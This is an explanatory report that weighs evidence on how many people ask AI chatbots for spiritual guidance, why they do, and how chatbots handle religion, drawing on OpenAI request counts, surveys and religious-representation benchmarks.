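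Requests about Christianity were especially likely to concern scripture. Nearly half, or almost 12 million a week, were about Bible passages, and 13%, or about 3 million, were about worship, sermons or church practices. If the 22 million requests about religious texts include all the Bible requests, about 10 million concerned other scriptures, such as the Quran, the Torah and the Bhagavad Gita. That would be 22% of the requests that weren't about Christianity. The State of the Bible survey also suggested that questions about the Bible are more common among Americans than requests for guidance.

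The true share of requests for guidance could be well below or well above 23%. The 23% includes requests about beliefs, such as what Calvinists think about free will, which a philosophy student might send. It also leaves out some requests that the person would call guidance. For example, someone who asks how to observe Lent after years away from church is counted as asking about a practice.

Seasonal patterns are better evidence that believers send many of these requests. OpenAI found that requests about Islam rose around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and requests about Christianity rose around Easter. Homework requests would follow the school calendar instead. But holidays also prompt questions from people who don't observe them, such as a manager scheduling shifts during Ramadan. It is hard to say how much of the traffic is devotional without knowing how large the increases were.

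OpenAI's count of requests can't establish the company's claim, quoted in Christian Today, that people use AI "to deepen their understanding of their faith, not to replace it". The count records only what people typed, and the same question about forgiveness could come from a man who will discuss the answer with his priest on Sunday or from one who has stopped going to church because ChatGPT is easier. The claim also suits OpenAI's stated position that AI should not replace spiritual guidance.

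### How a message comes to count as religious

Neither The Christian Post nor Christian Today explains how OpenAI identified the religious requests, but OpenAI's other research gives some clues. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT’s most searched* (2025) reported that, for a large study of ChatGPT use in 2025, the company had its own AI sort the conversations so that no researcher needed to read them. This kind of software, called a classifier, assigns each message to a category that the researchers have described in advance.

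OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated page on how people use ChatGPT, uses a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026. The sample covers free and individual paid plans but not the accounts of companies and other institutions. The religion analysis also ends in September 2026, so it may well use the same data. If so, it would miss a pastor who writes sermons on a church's business account but include nearly everyone who asks about faith privately.

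The Signals page sorts messages into "asking" (looking for information), "doing" (wanting ChatGPT to produce something) and "expressing" (sharing views or feelings without wanting either). A message saying that God feels far away is "expressing". News reports on the religion analysis mention only "requests". If OpenAI counted only literal requests, it left out some of the most personal messages.

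A classifier may also fail to recognize some requests as religious. In *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, published in The Wild Hunt, a news site for modern Pagans, Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asks how OpenAI recognizes and counts requests about minority practices. OpenAI gives no figure for Paganism or witchcraft. Most questions about Easter are easy to identify, but a request for a full-moon ritual could be misclassified as creative writing, a question about herbs as gardening, and a tarot reading as a game.

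Pagan use could exceed the 14% of requests outside the five named religions, because that figure includes only messages that the classifier recognized as religious. A spell that it filed under creative writing isn't among the 70 million. This affects comparisons with the NPR/Ipsos poll, where respondents decided for themselves what was spiritual. The witchcraft practitioner in NPR's story could say yes to the pollster and still be missing from OpenAI's count.

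### Is it 0.3% of messages or 5%?

Seventy million requests a week is a small part of what ChatGPT handles. In July 2025, OpenAI counted about 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or about 26 each. *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, quotes Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, as saying in November that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 1 billion 60 days earlier. If they still send 26 messages each, the weekly total is now about 31 billion.

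Religious requests would then be between 0.2% (70 million of 31 billion) and 0.4% (70 million of 18 billion) of all messages. The true figure for the year that OpenAI studied is probably around 0.3%. More than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about health care, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), and The Washington Post puts games and role play at 0.4%. Fry also said that ChatGPT makes 1.5 billion images a week, about 21 for every religious request.

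The Consortium for Evaluation of Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI) found that about 5% of the queries in a public dataset were religious, as The Economist reported in *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*. The group, which also tests how AI models handle faith, is made up of researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. Its estimate is between 13 and 22 times OpenAI's. If the 5% share held for ChatGPT, religion would be about as common a subject as health care, with roughly a billion messages a week.

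Several differences could contribute to the gap:

- **The people.** Public datasets contain conversations that users have allowed researchers to publish. For one of the best known, WildChat, researchers offered free use of ChatGPT in exchange for permission. People who accept such an offer are not typical users, and in a dataset of modest size a few enthusiasts can noticeably raise the share of an uncommon subject.
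- **The definition.** Questions about guilt, marriage or grief often have a religious side even if nobody mentions God. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) lists exactly these subjects in its account of the consortium's work. Researchers interested in where faith bears on ordinary life may count such questions as religious, while a classifier looking for named religions, texts and holidays would pass over most of them.
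- **The unit.** OpenAI may have counted a whole conversation as one request. If users send five messages in an average conversation, the 70 million should be compared with 3.6 to 6.2 billion conversations, which gives a share of 1.1% to 1.9%.
- **Classifier errors.** False alarms inflate a rare subject just as false answers inflate a rare behavior in a poll. If 0.4% of messages are truly religious and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will report 1.4%.

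None of these would have to be extreme to explain the gap. It would disappear if OpenAI counted conversations and the consortium's definition was three or four times as broad as OpenAI's.

OpenAI's classifier flagged at most about 0.4% of all messages, so the share of ordinary messages it wrongly flagged must be even smaller. Classifiers that flag so few messages usually miss borderline cases, which suggests that the 70 million is an undercount. It is still a better estimate of how much people talk to ChatGPT about religion than the 5% from a public dataset, because it comes from the service itself and covers a full year. The 5% may be closer to the share of conversations in which a religious person would see a religious question.

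### Why the requests can't confirm the 11%

The NPR/Ipsos poll counted American adults who had ever sought spiritual guidance from any AI tool, while OpenAI counted requests to ChatGPT worldwide. Estimating the number of people from those requests would require knowing how many each person sends, which would greatly affect the estimate.

If all 16 million weekly requests about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance were for guidance, they would add up to 832 million requests for guidance a year. ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users at the end of the period. If 11% of them had sent these requests, each would have sent between seven and eight in the year, which sounds reasonable. If only 3% had sent them, the average would be 28, or about one every two weeks, which a believer with a daily prayer routine could easily reach. If 30% had, the average would be fewer than three. The published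 figures give no reason to prefer one of these percentages over the others.

The figures also don't show how many requests came from Americans. If a tenth did, that would be 83 million a year in this category, or between four and five for each of the 18 million adults in the poll's estimate. The numbers are again consistent, but they would be almost as consistent if the poll were wrong by half. Also, some of the 18 million used Gemini or another chatbot instead, or last asked such a question in 2024.

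Request counts can still show that a survey figure is much too high, because everyone who has asked must have sent at least one request. The NPR/Ipsos estimate of 18 million people is well below that limit, since ChatGPT receives that many requests in this category in eight days.

Barna's figure for the past month, about one-third of practicing Christians, is harder to reconcile with ChatGPT's usage. If a quarter of American adults are practicing Christians, a third of that group is 22 million people. ChatGPT receives about 103 million requests about Christianity a month worldwide, including from Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines. Five requests from each of the 22 million would account for all of them. Other chatbots must have handled some of these questions, and OpenAI's classifier must have missed some, so the comparison doesn't refute Barna. But it suggests that most of those Christians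 asked very little or that one-third is too high.

### Faith apps and chatbots that speak as Jesus

OpenAI's count also leaves out products made for religious use. Developers usually build these by renting access to an existing language model and adding some combination of standing instructions, a search step and filters. The instructions, which the user doesn't see, might tell the model to answer as a Baptist pastor would. The search step finds relevant passages in a library of approved texts and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. The filters then check the answer. The Economist's article quotes Nick Skytland of Gloo, the church technology company behind some of the Barna research, on "harnesses" of this kind, which are meant to keep chatbots "theologically aligned". Some developers also train the model further on religious texts.

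The simplest version is a custom ChatGPT, which differs from the ordinary one mostly in the material it is given. In a February 2026 feature for Reuters, Richter describes how Justin Lester, a Baptist pastor in Vallejo, California, built one that turns his sermons into material for small groups. Other leaders in the church use it to write lessons.

Bible Chat is an app in which users ask questions about scripture and their own lives. It had more than 30 million downloads by September 2025. That number counts everyone who ever installed the app, including those who deleted it the same day, so it doesn't measure current use. Conversations with the app can be very personal. *Millions turn to AI chatbots for spiritual guidance and confession*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times, describes Delphine Collins, a preschool teacher in Detroit who shared her health problems on Bible Chat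 and found more support there than at her church.

News stories often mention Hallow, a Catholic app, alongside Bible Chat, but much of what it offers is recorded prayer and meditation, so someone can use it daily for years without asking an AI anything. A great many people installed Hallow within a few days in February 2024, when it reached the top of Apple's App Store, but we can't tell from that ranking how many of them wanted advice from a chatbot.

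Smaller projects focus on a single scripture or teacher. Scientific American reported in 2024 that hundreds of thousands of people had used QuranGPT, which answers questions from the Quran, and that traffic crashed it within hours of its release. The magazine also lists Gita GPT, Buddhabot, and chatbots that imitate the Apostle Paul and Martin Luther. Even within one tradition, people can disagree about what a chatbot should say. Rabbi Gilah Langner told AFP that Jewish religious law has many interpretations. Developers choose among them when they select a chatbot's texts and write its instructions.

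Chatbots that speak as Jesus or God answer in the first person. A general chatbot asked about forgiveness will usually explain what Christians believe, while one instructed to be Jesus can tell the user, "I forgive you." The model may be the same, but the second answer implies an authority that no pastor would claim. On Character.AI, a site where people talk to fictional and historical characters, users have had more than 13 million conversations with "Jesus Christ". That figure is a poor measure of how many people seek guidance there, since one person can start a hundred conversations and some users were probably teenagers playing around.

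A researcher who studies AI and religion writes in Asia Times (2026) that there are no official statistics on how many people turn to chatbots for companionship, advice and spiritual guidance.

Some users of these apps may also be missing from both the 11% and the 61% in the NPR/Ipsos poll because they think of Bible Chat as a Bible app, not an AI tool.

### Tarot cards and birth charts

Some people ask AI for spiritual guidance outside organized religion. Dazed interviewed Mehndyi Gbadyu, who has used ChatGPT to interpret astrological placements and dream symbols, explore ideas about past lives, and draw up spiritual plans. Gbadyu likes that ChatGPT suggests steps to take.

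Tarot apps and general chatbots draw cards differently. A dedicated app normally shuffles a virtual deck with a random number generator and passes the chosen cards to a language model, which writes the interpretation. A general chatbot asked to draw three cards may not shuffle a deck. Unless it runs a program to pick the cards, the model produces card names that are likely to come next in the text, and famous ones such as the Fool or the Tower can turn up more often than they would in a fair draw. The user's earlier messages, such as a question about a divorce, may also influence which cards appear, which is a serious problem for someone who believes in tarot. Astrology has a similar weakness because a birth chart requires exact calculations of the planets' positions. An astrology app does these with ordinary software, but a language model working alone may get them wrong.

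There is even less data on how many people use AI for tarot than on how many use faith apps, but the potential audience is large. Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 30% of American adults consult astrology, tarot cards or a fortune teller at least once a year, most of them just for fun. If one in ten of them had asked an AI tool for a reading and considered it spiritual guidance, they would make up 3% of all adults, nearly half of the 6.7% in the NPR/Ipsos poll.

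## Who seeks spiritual guidance from AI, and why?

Only about 68 people in the NPR/Ipsos poll reported using AI for spiritual guidance, too few to describe as a group, so evidence about who does this has to come from elsewhere. The most detailed study is *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026), led by psychologists at Boston College. It found that religious Americans ask chatbots for moral advice more often than other Americans do.

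Moral advice differs slightly from spiritual guidance. An atheist who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague wants only moral advice, while a widow's request for a prayer to say at a graveside is purely spiritual. Many questions are both moral and spiritual, such as whether a believer has to forgive a violent father.

### Religious people ask more often

The researchers ran two studies with Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first had 348 participants in March 2025 and the second had 347 in September 2025. Both samples were balanced by sex, age, ethnicity and politics, but not by religion. About 58% of the participants were Christian and 27% were atheist or agnostic. Each study included only four Muslims and four Jews, so the results are mostly about Christians and people without a religion. The researchers registered their hypotheses before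 collecting the data, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result afterwards.

Participants reported how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). They also rated how religious they were and reported how often they prayed and attended services. The "Religious Behavior Score" is the average of the prayer and attendance answers.

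More religious people asked AI for moral advice more often on both measures. The correlation (0 means no relationship, 1 a perfect one) was 0.21 and 0.27 for self-rated religiosity and 0.31 and 0.33 for religious behavior. These links are modest, since religious behavior accounts for 10% or 11% (the correlation squared) of the variation in how often people asked.

Age, education, income, social status and politics explain little of the link between religious behavior and asking AI. After the researchers adjusted for all five, each extra point of religious behavior still went with 0.30 more points of asking AI in both studies. Someone who prays and worships every day would therefore score 1.8 points higher on the seven-point scale than someone who never does either.

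To find out why religious behavior is linked to asking AI, the researchers used mediation analysis, which splits a link into parts that run through other variables. One possible explanation was a general habit of seeking moral advice, which they measured with 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. In the first study, each additional point of religious behavior was associated with 0.256 more points of this habit. Each additional point of the habit was associated with 0.882 more points of asking AI, holding the other variables in the model constant. Multiplying the two gives 0.226, about 70% of the total link of 0.32.

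| Part of the link between religious behavior and asking AI | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Through seeking moral advice in general | 0.226 | 0.162 |
| Through seeing AI as a moral authority | 0.067 | 0.081 |
| Left over | 0.026 | 0.106 |
| Total, including some negligible parts | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Religious people seem to turn to AI for guidance more often mainly because they seek more guidance from everyone. They are also somewhat more willing to see a chatbot as a trusted authority on moral questions.

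The data did not support three other explanations. Religious participants were more likely to believe that moral questions have objective answers, but this belief was almost unrelated to asking AI. Seeing chatbots as humanlike and respecting authority each seemed to explain part of the link when tested alone, but neither added anything once the model included the general habit and AI's perceived authority.

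DeSteno (2026), who co-wrote the paper, later made a stronger claim in *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI*, an op-ed for The Washington Post. He wrote that the pattern held after adjusting for people's tendency to seek moral advice from any source. In the paper, that adjustment removes most of the pattern. The link with religious behavior falls from 0.32 to 0.06 in the first study, which could easily be chance, and from 0.36 to 0.12 in the second. The smaller path through AI's authority remains in both studies.

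The paper's conclusion that religious people are receptive to AI "not despite their religiosity, but because of it" also goes too far. The researchers surveyed each person once, and they acknowledge in their limitations section that such data can't establish causes. Anxiety might lead someone to seek advice both at church and from ChatGPT, without either habit causing the other. Mediation analysis doesn't solve this problem, because the multiplication can be done even if the assumed order of causes is wrong.

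The answers are also self-reports. Zheng and colleagues suspect that some religious participants hid their use of AI because their community would disapprove, in which case the true link is stronger than the measured one. But some participants may have picked high numbers for every question, which would make them appear both devout and likely to consult every source, including chatbots. The researchers removed anyone who failed an attention check. Careless high answers should also have produced an association between belief in objective morality and asking AI, but that association was close to zero. Such answers may have inflated the link with religiosity, but they probably don't explain all of it.

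### Why ask a chatbot?

The best survey on motives is Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), which covers 1,000 adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes. The polling firm YouGov found them by screening more than 4,000 internet users in May 2026, and they represent about 27% of those users. Their answers don't describe the general public or AI users in general. "Emotional or social" is also a loose category, since 45% of the 1,000 called AI just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator.

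In the Elon survey, 26% of the adults who were asked had used AI to explore "spiritual, religious, philosophical beliefs". The question went to only 27% of the adults screened, so these users make up 7% of everyone screened (0.27 × 0.26), very close to the 6.7% in the NPR/Ipsos poll. The match is partly luck. Including philosophy raises the Elon figure, while leaving out the other 73% of adults lowers it, since some of them must have asked a chatbot about faith.

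Age made little difference (27% of respondents under 45 and 23% of older ones), although Barna found that younger adults are clearly more trusting of AI's spiritual advice. The rates for men and women were almost identical. The published tables don't show the motives of the 26% separately, so the figures below describe all 1,000 respondents.

The most obvious reason to ask a chatbot is that it is always available, even at three in the morning when a pastor is asleep. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analyzed Reddit discussions about turning to AI for support and found that people valued being able to reach it at any time. Jackson (2025), in the New York Times article *Finding God in the App Store*, likens religious chatbots to on-call priests, imams or rabbis. Neither source shows how often availability is the deciding reason. Zheng and colleagues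 found that the link between religious behavior and asking AI for moral advice was not clearly stronger among participants who considered AI more accessible for that purpose. Availability may therefore lead people in general to ask more often without explaining why more religious people ask the most.

Privacy is a more complicated motive. In the Elon survey, 39% said they told AI things they would not tell other people. Yet only 31% trusted "completely" or "quite a lot" that their conversations were private, and 22% didn't trust this at all. At least 8% of respondents (39 − 31) must therefore confide in AI without much trust that their conversations are private. They presumably want privacy from people they know. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), a study of how people react to ideas for AI prayer tools, one participant expected to share things with AI that were hard to tell other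 people, and to pray more honestly as a result. Others disliked having any technology between themselves and God.

Freedom from judgment is a closely related reason. Fifty-eight percent of the Elon respondents never felt judged after talking to AI, and another 25% rarely did. The remaining 16% felt judged at least sometimes, which is more than one might expect given how often chatbots are criticized for flattery. These figures come from people who still use AI this way, so they may leave out people who stopped because they felt badly judged. Huang and colleagues add that a chatbot places no burden on anyone, so a person can talk about the same grief repeatedly without wearing out a friend.

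However, fear of judgment does not explain why religious people ask AI more. Zheng and colleagues measured it with a standard questionnaire and found no clear relationship with religious behavior. Fear of judgment could still matter for both believers and nonbelievers, because the researchers looked only for differences between the two groups.

Some doubts are hard to take to clergy. A deacon who no longer believes in the resurrection could lose a position and friends by telling the pastor, but risks neither by telling a chatbot. There is little evidence that people often take such doubts to chatbots. Jackson writes that tens of millions of people are confessing their secrets to religious chatbots, but that figure probably reflects app downloads. The 39% who tell AI things they wouldn't tell others could be hiding them from a spouse or a boss rather than from clergy. None of these surveys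 includes a question about what people keep from their clergy.

Other people may have no clergy or congregation to turn to. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that chatbots fill in where religious authorities are "distant, contested, or unavailable". The Elon survey allows a rough check, because Rainie and Husser divide respondents by how sociable they are. Among the least sociable, 23% would rather talk with AI than with friends or family, compared with 4% of the most sociable. But the two groups explore spiritual or philosophical beliefs with AI at similar rates, 29% and 25%. If each group is about a third of the sample, the margin of error on that difference is around 8 points. Isolation seems to draw people to chatbots for company much more than for spiritual questions. Sociability is an imperfect measure of access to a congregation, though, since a sociable person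 in a small town may live hours from the nearest mosque.

The data are most persuasive on habit. People who already ask AI about their taxes and their knees may ask it about God because the window is open. The Elon results by frequency of use fit this well:

| Has used AI to explore | A few times a year | A few times a month or week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health or lifestyle | 44% | 62% | 80% |
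| Finances | 11% | 35% | 57% |
| Family matters | 6% | 25% | 45% |
| Spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs | 7% | 23% | 34% |

The first column covers only about 80 people, but the gap between the other two is much too large to be due to chance. People who use AI more often are more likely to use it for spiritual guidance. The same is true of every other subject, and the rise is steeper for family matters. If faith had brought most of these people to AI, spiritual use should be common even among those who rarely use AI. Some people may use AI daily because they pray with it, but there can't be enough of them to produce the same pattern for finances.

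Barna's *Practicing Christians are Adopting AI Rapidly* similarly finds that asking about faith is among the least common uses of AI, even for practicing Christians. Before chatbots existed, many Muslims were already looking up religious rulings online instead of asking a scholar, a practice called "Sheikh Google" that Ahmad (2026) describes in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*. Today's Islamic chatbots answer the same sort of question in conversation.

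If habit is the main reason people seek spiritual guidance from AI, the number who have done so should grow with general use. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of adults used a language model weekly, up from 52% in early 2025.

### Why some users speak of AI in religious terms

Some people come to talk about a chatbot as an oracle or even a god. In TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God* (2025), Beth Singler, an anthropologist who teaches digital religion at the University of Zurich, attributes this to "a combination of design choices and the human tendency to deify".

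Companies want people to keep using their products, so they build chatbots that reply at once, agree readily and praise users. People tend to see agency in inanimate things, and when a thing also speaks fluently, they take it to be intelligent and perhaps wise. Chatbots are trained on so much text that they also seem to know everything. A being that knows everything, always answers and is kind to whoever calls on it is close to what many religions mean by a god.

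The conversation can then strengthen the impression. Language models are trained on scripture, sermons and mystical writing, so a user who steers toward the mystical gets a mystical reply, which may look like confirmation. Singler also blames the way people talk about AI. When Elon Musk said in 2014 that with AI "we risk summoning the demon", some listeners took it literally.

The surveys support some parts of this account better than others, and suggest that how knowledgeable AI seems may matter more than how human it seems. In the Elon survey, 54% of respondents thought AI was smarter than they were, 32% of them "a lot smarter", and 35% said it seemed to agree with them too much. In the Boston College studies, seeing AI as a moral authority helped explain why religious people consulted it, but seeing it as humanlike had no separate effect. However, most people in these surveys were ordinary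 users, and Singler is explaining a much smaller group, a few of whom develop delusions.

Singler compares the present with the rise of Spiritualism, the 19th-century movement whose followers believed they could communicate with the dead. In 1844, Samuel Morse sent a telegraph message from Washington to Baltimore. Four years later, the Fox sisters of Hydesville, New York, said they were exchanging coded knocks with a spirit in their house. The telegraph had shown that invisible signals could carry messages between cities, which made it easier to believe that they could also carry messages from the dead. One of the movement's newspapers was called the *Spiritual Telegraph*.

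The parallel with the telegraph shows that a new way of communicating can inspire religious ideas without anyone intending it. But the telegraph only gave Spiritualists a picture of how spirits might send messages, and people did not ask the device itself for advice. A chatbot writes its own answers, so a user can mistake it for a spirit.

### Does AI add to religious life or replace it?

People who already pray and worship may use AI as one more resource, like a study Bible or a podcast. If so, the devout should use it most. But AI may instead be a substitute for a congregation among people who don't have one, in which case use should be highest among people outside organized religion.

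The Boston College results favor the view that AI complements other sources of advice, as Zheng and colleagues conclude. People who engaged in more religious behavior tended to ask AI more often, mostly as part of a wider habit of asking for advice. In the second study, this link was stronger among people with better access to other advisers. If AI were a substitute for those advisers, the link should have been weaker in this group.

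That last result is weaker than it looks. It did not hold when the researchers used self-rated religiosity, or when they measured interest in AI's advice instead of how often people sought it. More importantly, their measure of access left out clergy and every other religious source. The result can suggest that AI isn't replacing friends and family, but it can't show whether AI is replacing clergy.

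The Religious Behavior Score has a similar problem because it averages prayer and attendance. A woman who prays daily and never attends services gets (7 + 1) / 2 = 4, the same as someone who does both fairly often. People like her might use a chatbot in place of a church, but the score doesn't distinguish them. The data are public, so other researchers could separate prayer from attendance and see which is associated with asking AI for spiritual guidance.

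Barna's results also lend some support to the first reading. Practicing Christians were slightly more likely than other Christians to trust AI's spiritual advice as much as a pastor's, although people who had drifted away from church might have been expected to trust it more. The gap is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of the opposite pattern. One in three practicing Christians also want their pastor's guidance on AI, which they would be unlikely to want if they had replaced the pastor with it. In the State of the Bible survey, the people most engaged with scripture often used AI for biblical insights.

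The case for replacement rests mainly on individual stories and Reddit posts, and some of the stories are ambiguous. For example, the Detroit teacher who found more support on Bible Chat than at church did have a church. Even among people in the Elon survey who already used AI for emotional or social purposes, 59% would rather talk with friends or family, and only 11% preferred AI.

On balance, the evidence suggests that AI supplements religious life, at least for the people most likely to ask it for spiritual guidance. It is unknown whether AI gradually draws them away from their congregations, because each of these surveys polled people only once.

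A higher rate among the devout also doesn't mean that most people who seek spiritual guidance from AI are devout. Suppose that a third of American adults attend services regularly and 10% of them have sought such guidance, compared with 5% of everyone else. That makes 6.7% of all adults, the same as in the NPR/Ipsos poll. Regular worshippers would be twice as likely to have done so, yet half of the 18 million people who had would not attend services regularly. Some of them would otherwise have gone to a priest or rabbi, and others would have asked nobody.

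## How do chatbots answer when faith is at stake?

Someone who asks a rabbi how to forgive a parent knows roughly where the advice comes from. A chatbot's answer depends on several things the user can't see and on small choices of wording the user may not think about.

### From question to answer

Suppose someone types "How do I forgive my father?" into a general chatbot and says nothing about religion.

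The earliest influence is the training text, which includes sermons on forgiving a parent as well as therapists' blogs, advice columns and online forums. From this text, the model learns which words tend to follow a question about forgiving a parent. Different text produces a different model. Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, rated God as extremely important when The Economist gave it survey questions, according to *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that quotes the magazine at length.

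Developers then tune the model. They pay people to compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many thousands of these choices they train a second model, called a reward model, to give every answer a score r. The usual formula is

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time. Developers adjust the chatbot until its answers earn high scores, which can exaggerate a mild preference among raters. If 60% of raters prefer a list of steps and a mention of therapy over a suggestion to pray, the tuned chatbot may list steps and mention therapy nearly every time.

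Companies also tune models to follow written principles. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published principles barely mention religion. The researchers suspect that chatbots' avoidance of the subject was unplanned and grew out of a general preference for safe, therapeutic advice.

When the user sends the question, the company adds its own hidden instructions. TrueCatholic AI (2026), the maker of a Catholic chatbot, tested the effect of such instructions by putting 50 questions to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without instructions, the model scored 2.56 out of 5 for faithfulness to Catholic teaching. With the company's 2,700-line "doctrinal charter" added, it scored a perfect 5. The perfect score is unsurprising because TrueCatholic AI wrote both the charter and the test, but only the instructions changed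 between the two runs.

A chatbot's answer also depends on the user's own words and history. Many chatbots store notes from earlier conversations and add some of them to the model's input. If the user once mentioned teaching Sunday school, the model may receive that fact along with the question about the father, which makes it more likely to mention the parable of the prodigal son. Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so even identical input can produce different advice.

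A faith app searches its approved texts by converting every passage into a long list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. It converts the question the same way and selects the passages whose numbers are closest. The model might then receive the question about the father together with a paragraph on forgiveness from a catechism. It still writes the answer itself, so it can misread the paragraph or mix in something from its general training.

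### How often chatbots bring up religion

The most detailed tests of chatbots' answers come from CEFE-AI, the university consortium that found that about 5% of queries in a public dataset involved religion. It released three papers in May 2026. Its members have religious ties. Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026) notes that Brigham Young University is Latter-day Saint, Baylor is Baptist, Notre Dame is Catholic and Yeshiva is Jewish.

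Wingate and colleagues wanted to know whether models mention religion when a question doesn't. They call a failure to do so "omissive bias". To find realistic questions, they extracted about 1.2 million from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They used an AI model to select roughly 4,500 that were personal or moral and didn't mention religion, but seemed to need an answer that did. Further AI filtering and manual review left 205. The researchers added 138 from faith communities and universities, 60 of them from Latter-day Saint materials, for a total of 343.

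They then surveyed 1,125 American adults, each of whom rated ten questions. Respondents imagined each question coming up between "two ordinary people" and rated whether they would expect the answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The average rating was about 3, or "maybe".

The AllFaith Religious Representation Benchmark consists of the 150 questions on which people's expectations and the models' answers differed most. Wingate and colleagues asked 27 models, including GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each question once, with no company instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored each answer from 0 (no religion) to 4 (mostly religious), and the researchers then reduced the scores to yes or no. A single passing mention of religion counted as a yes.

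On average, 8.4% of answers contained one. Axios gives the results for three groups of questions:

| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned religion |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

These gaps are real for the 150 questions, but they overstate how far chatbots in general depart from what people expect, because the 150 were the 44% of questions with the largest mismatch. Chance also inflates the gaps. Only 32 or 33 people rated each question, which gives a margin of error of about 17 points on a figure like 59%, and questions whose ratings happened to come out high were more likely to be chosen.

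The yes/no scoring raises doubts too. As an example of an answer with no religion at all, the paper reproduces GPT 5.4's reply to someone who regrets many mistakes in the past year, but that reply ends by suggesting a therapist, a counselor, a "spiritual advisor" or a mentor. Under the judge's instructions, a passing mention in a list of options counts, so this answer arguably deserved a yes. For the human ratings, Wingate and colleagues don't explain which points on the five-point scale count as expecting religion. If "maybe" does, many of the 59% only thought religion might come up.

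The paper's other example is the question "How old is the universe?" About 65% of people expected the answer to include religion, but no model's answer did. Most users would probably be satisfied with 13.8 billion years. People can expect an ordinary acquaintance to bring up Genesis without wanting a chatbot to.

The full set of 343 questions provides better evidence than the worst mismatches, which the researchers picked out afterward. If chatbots mentioned religion rarely but at the right moments, they would mention it more on questions where people expected it. The correlation was only 0.257, so expectations accounted for about 7% of the variation in the models' scores. It was weak partly because the human ratings were noisy and mostly close to "maybe". Still, the models don't seem good at recognizing when people would find religion relevant.

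Wingate and colleagues also conclude that models treat religion as a philosophical subject, and mention it more readily for questions about death or truth than for practical troubles such as grief. But one part of the paper, along with the table, lists grief among the topics with the most religious mentions, while another part lists it among those with the fewest. The benchmark has only ten questions on grief, so one or two of them could change the ranking.

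Most of the 11% in the NPR/Ipsos poll presumably told the chatbot they wanted something spiritual. This study covers a larger group, people who don't mention God when they bring a chatbot the kind of trouble they might once have taken to clergy.

### More secular than any country

The Economist also found a secular lean, using a different method. It gave 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. Researchers use some of the answers to map each country on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from "survival" (economic security and safety) to "self-expression" (personal freedom). Most of the models landed near or beyond the rich Western democracies on this map, and OpenAI's models were more secular than the respondents in any country. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was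 the exception and was much more traditional, according to Why Evolution Is True.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) cites earlier research that also found that OpenAI's GPT models answered this survey more like people in Western countries than like people elsewhere. But the company behind a model is a poor guide to its position. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor writing about the Economist chart, notes that GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 are almost in the same place, while R1 and a later DeepSeek model are far apart. This suggests that choices in training and tuning matter more than where a company is based.

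Being more secular than any country is less extreme than it sounds, because a country's position is an average of believers and nonbelievers. Many individual Swedes or Japanese are more secular than their country and may be more secular than ChatGPT. The traditional-to-secular scale also covers more than religion. Its standard version includes questions on national pride, abortion and respect for authority as well as the importance of God. A chatbot has no nationality, so the question on national pride alone could move it toward the secular end.

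The result is still awkward for OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, according to Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026). About three quarters of humanity identifies with a religion, so a model more secular than every country surveyed is far from that average.

### What would a good answer include?

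The case for mentioning religion more often is that leaving it out isn't neutral. A chatbot that regularly suggests friends, teachers and therapists, but hardly ever a pastor or an imam, gives the impression that religious leaders aren't a usual source of help. *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), an evangelical test of 46 models, likewise found that most won't encourage users to go to church unless prompted. The omission matters little to a user who already belongs to a congregation, but more to someone who has drifted away and might have gone back if anyone had suggested it.

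When a chatbot brings up religion unasked, it can feel like proselytizing. A grieving atheist may find a suggestion to pray insulting, and someone who left an abusive church may find it painful. Most Americans also seem wary, since 73% told Pew that AI should play no role in advising people about their faith. But telling someone that a rabbi could help is different from giving a rabbi's advice, and many of the 73% might be glad to see a chatbot refer people to human beings.

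Wingate and colleagues propose a middle course they call calibration, in which a chatbot mentions religion when the context makes it relevant but doesn't assume that the user is religious. It could offer a religious resource as one option among several, ask whether the user would like that perspective, or suggest clergy, prayer or a religious community. It might answer the question about the father with its usual advice and add that many religions have practices for forgiving someone, in case the user would like to hear about them. That addition could be useful to a believer, and an atheist could easily ignore it.

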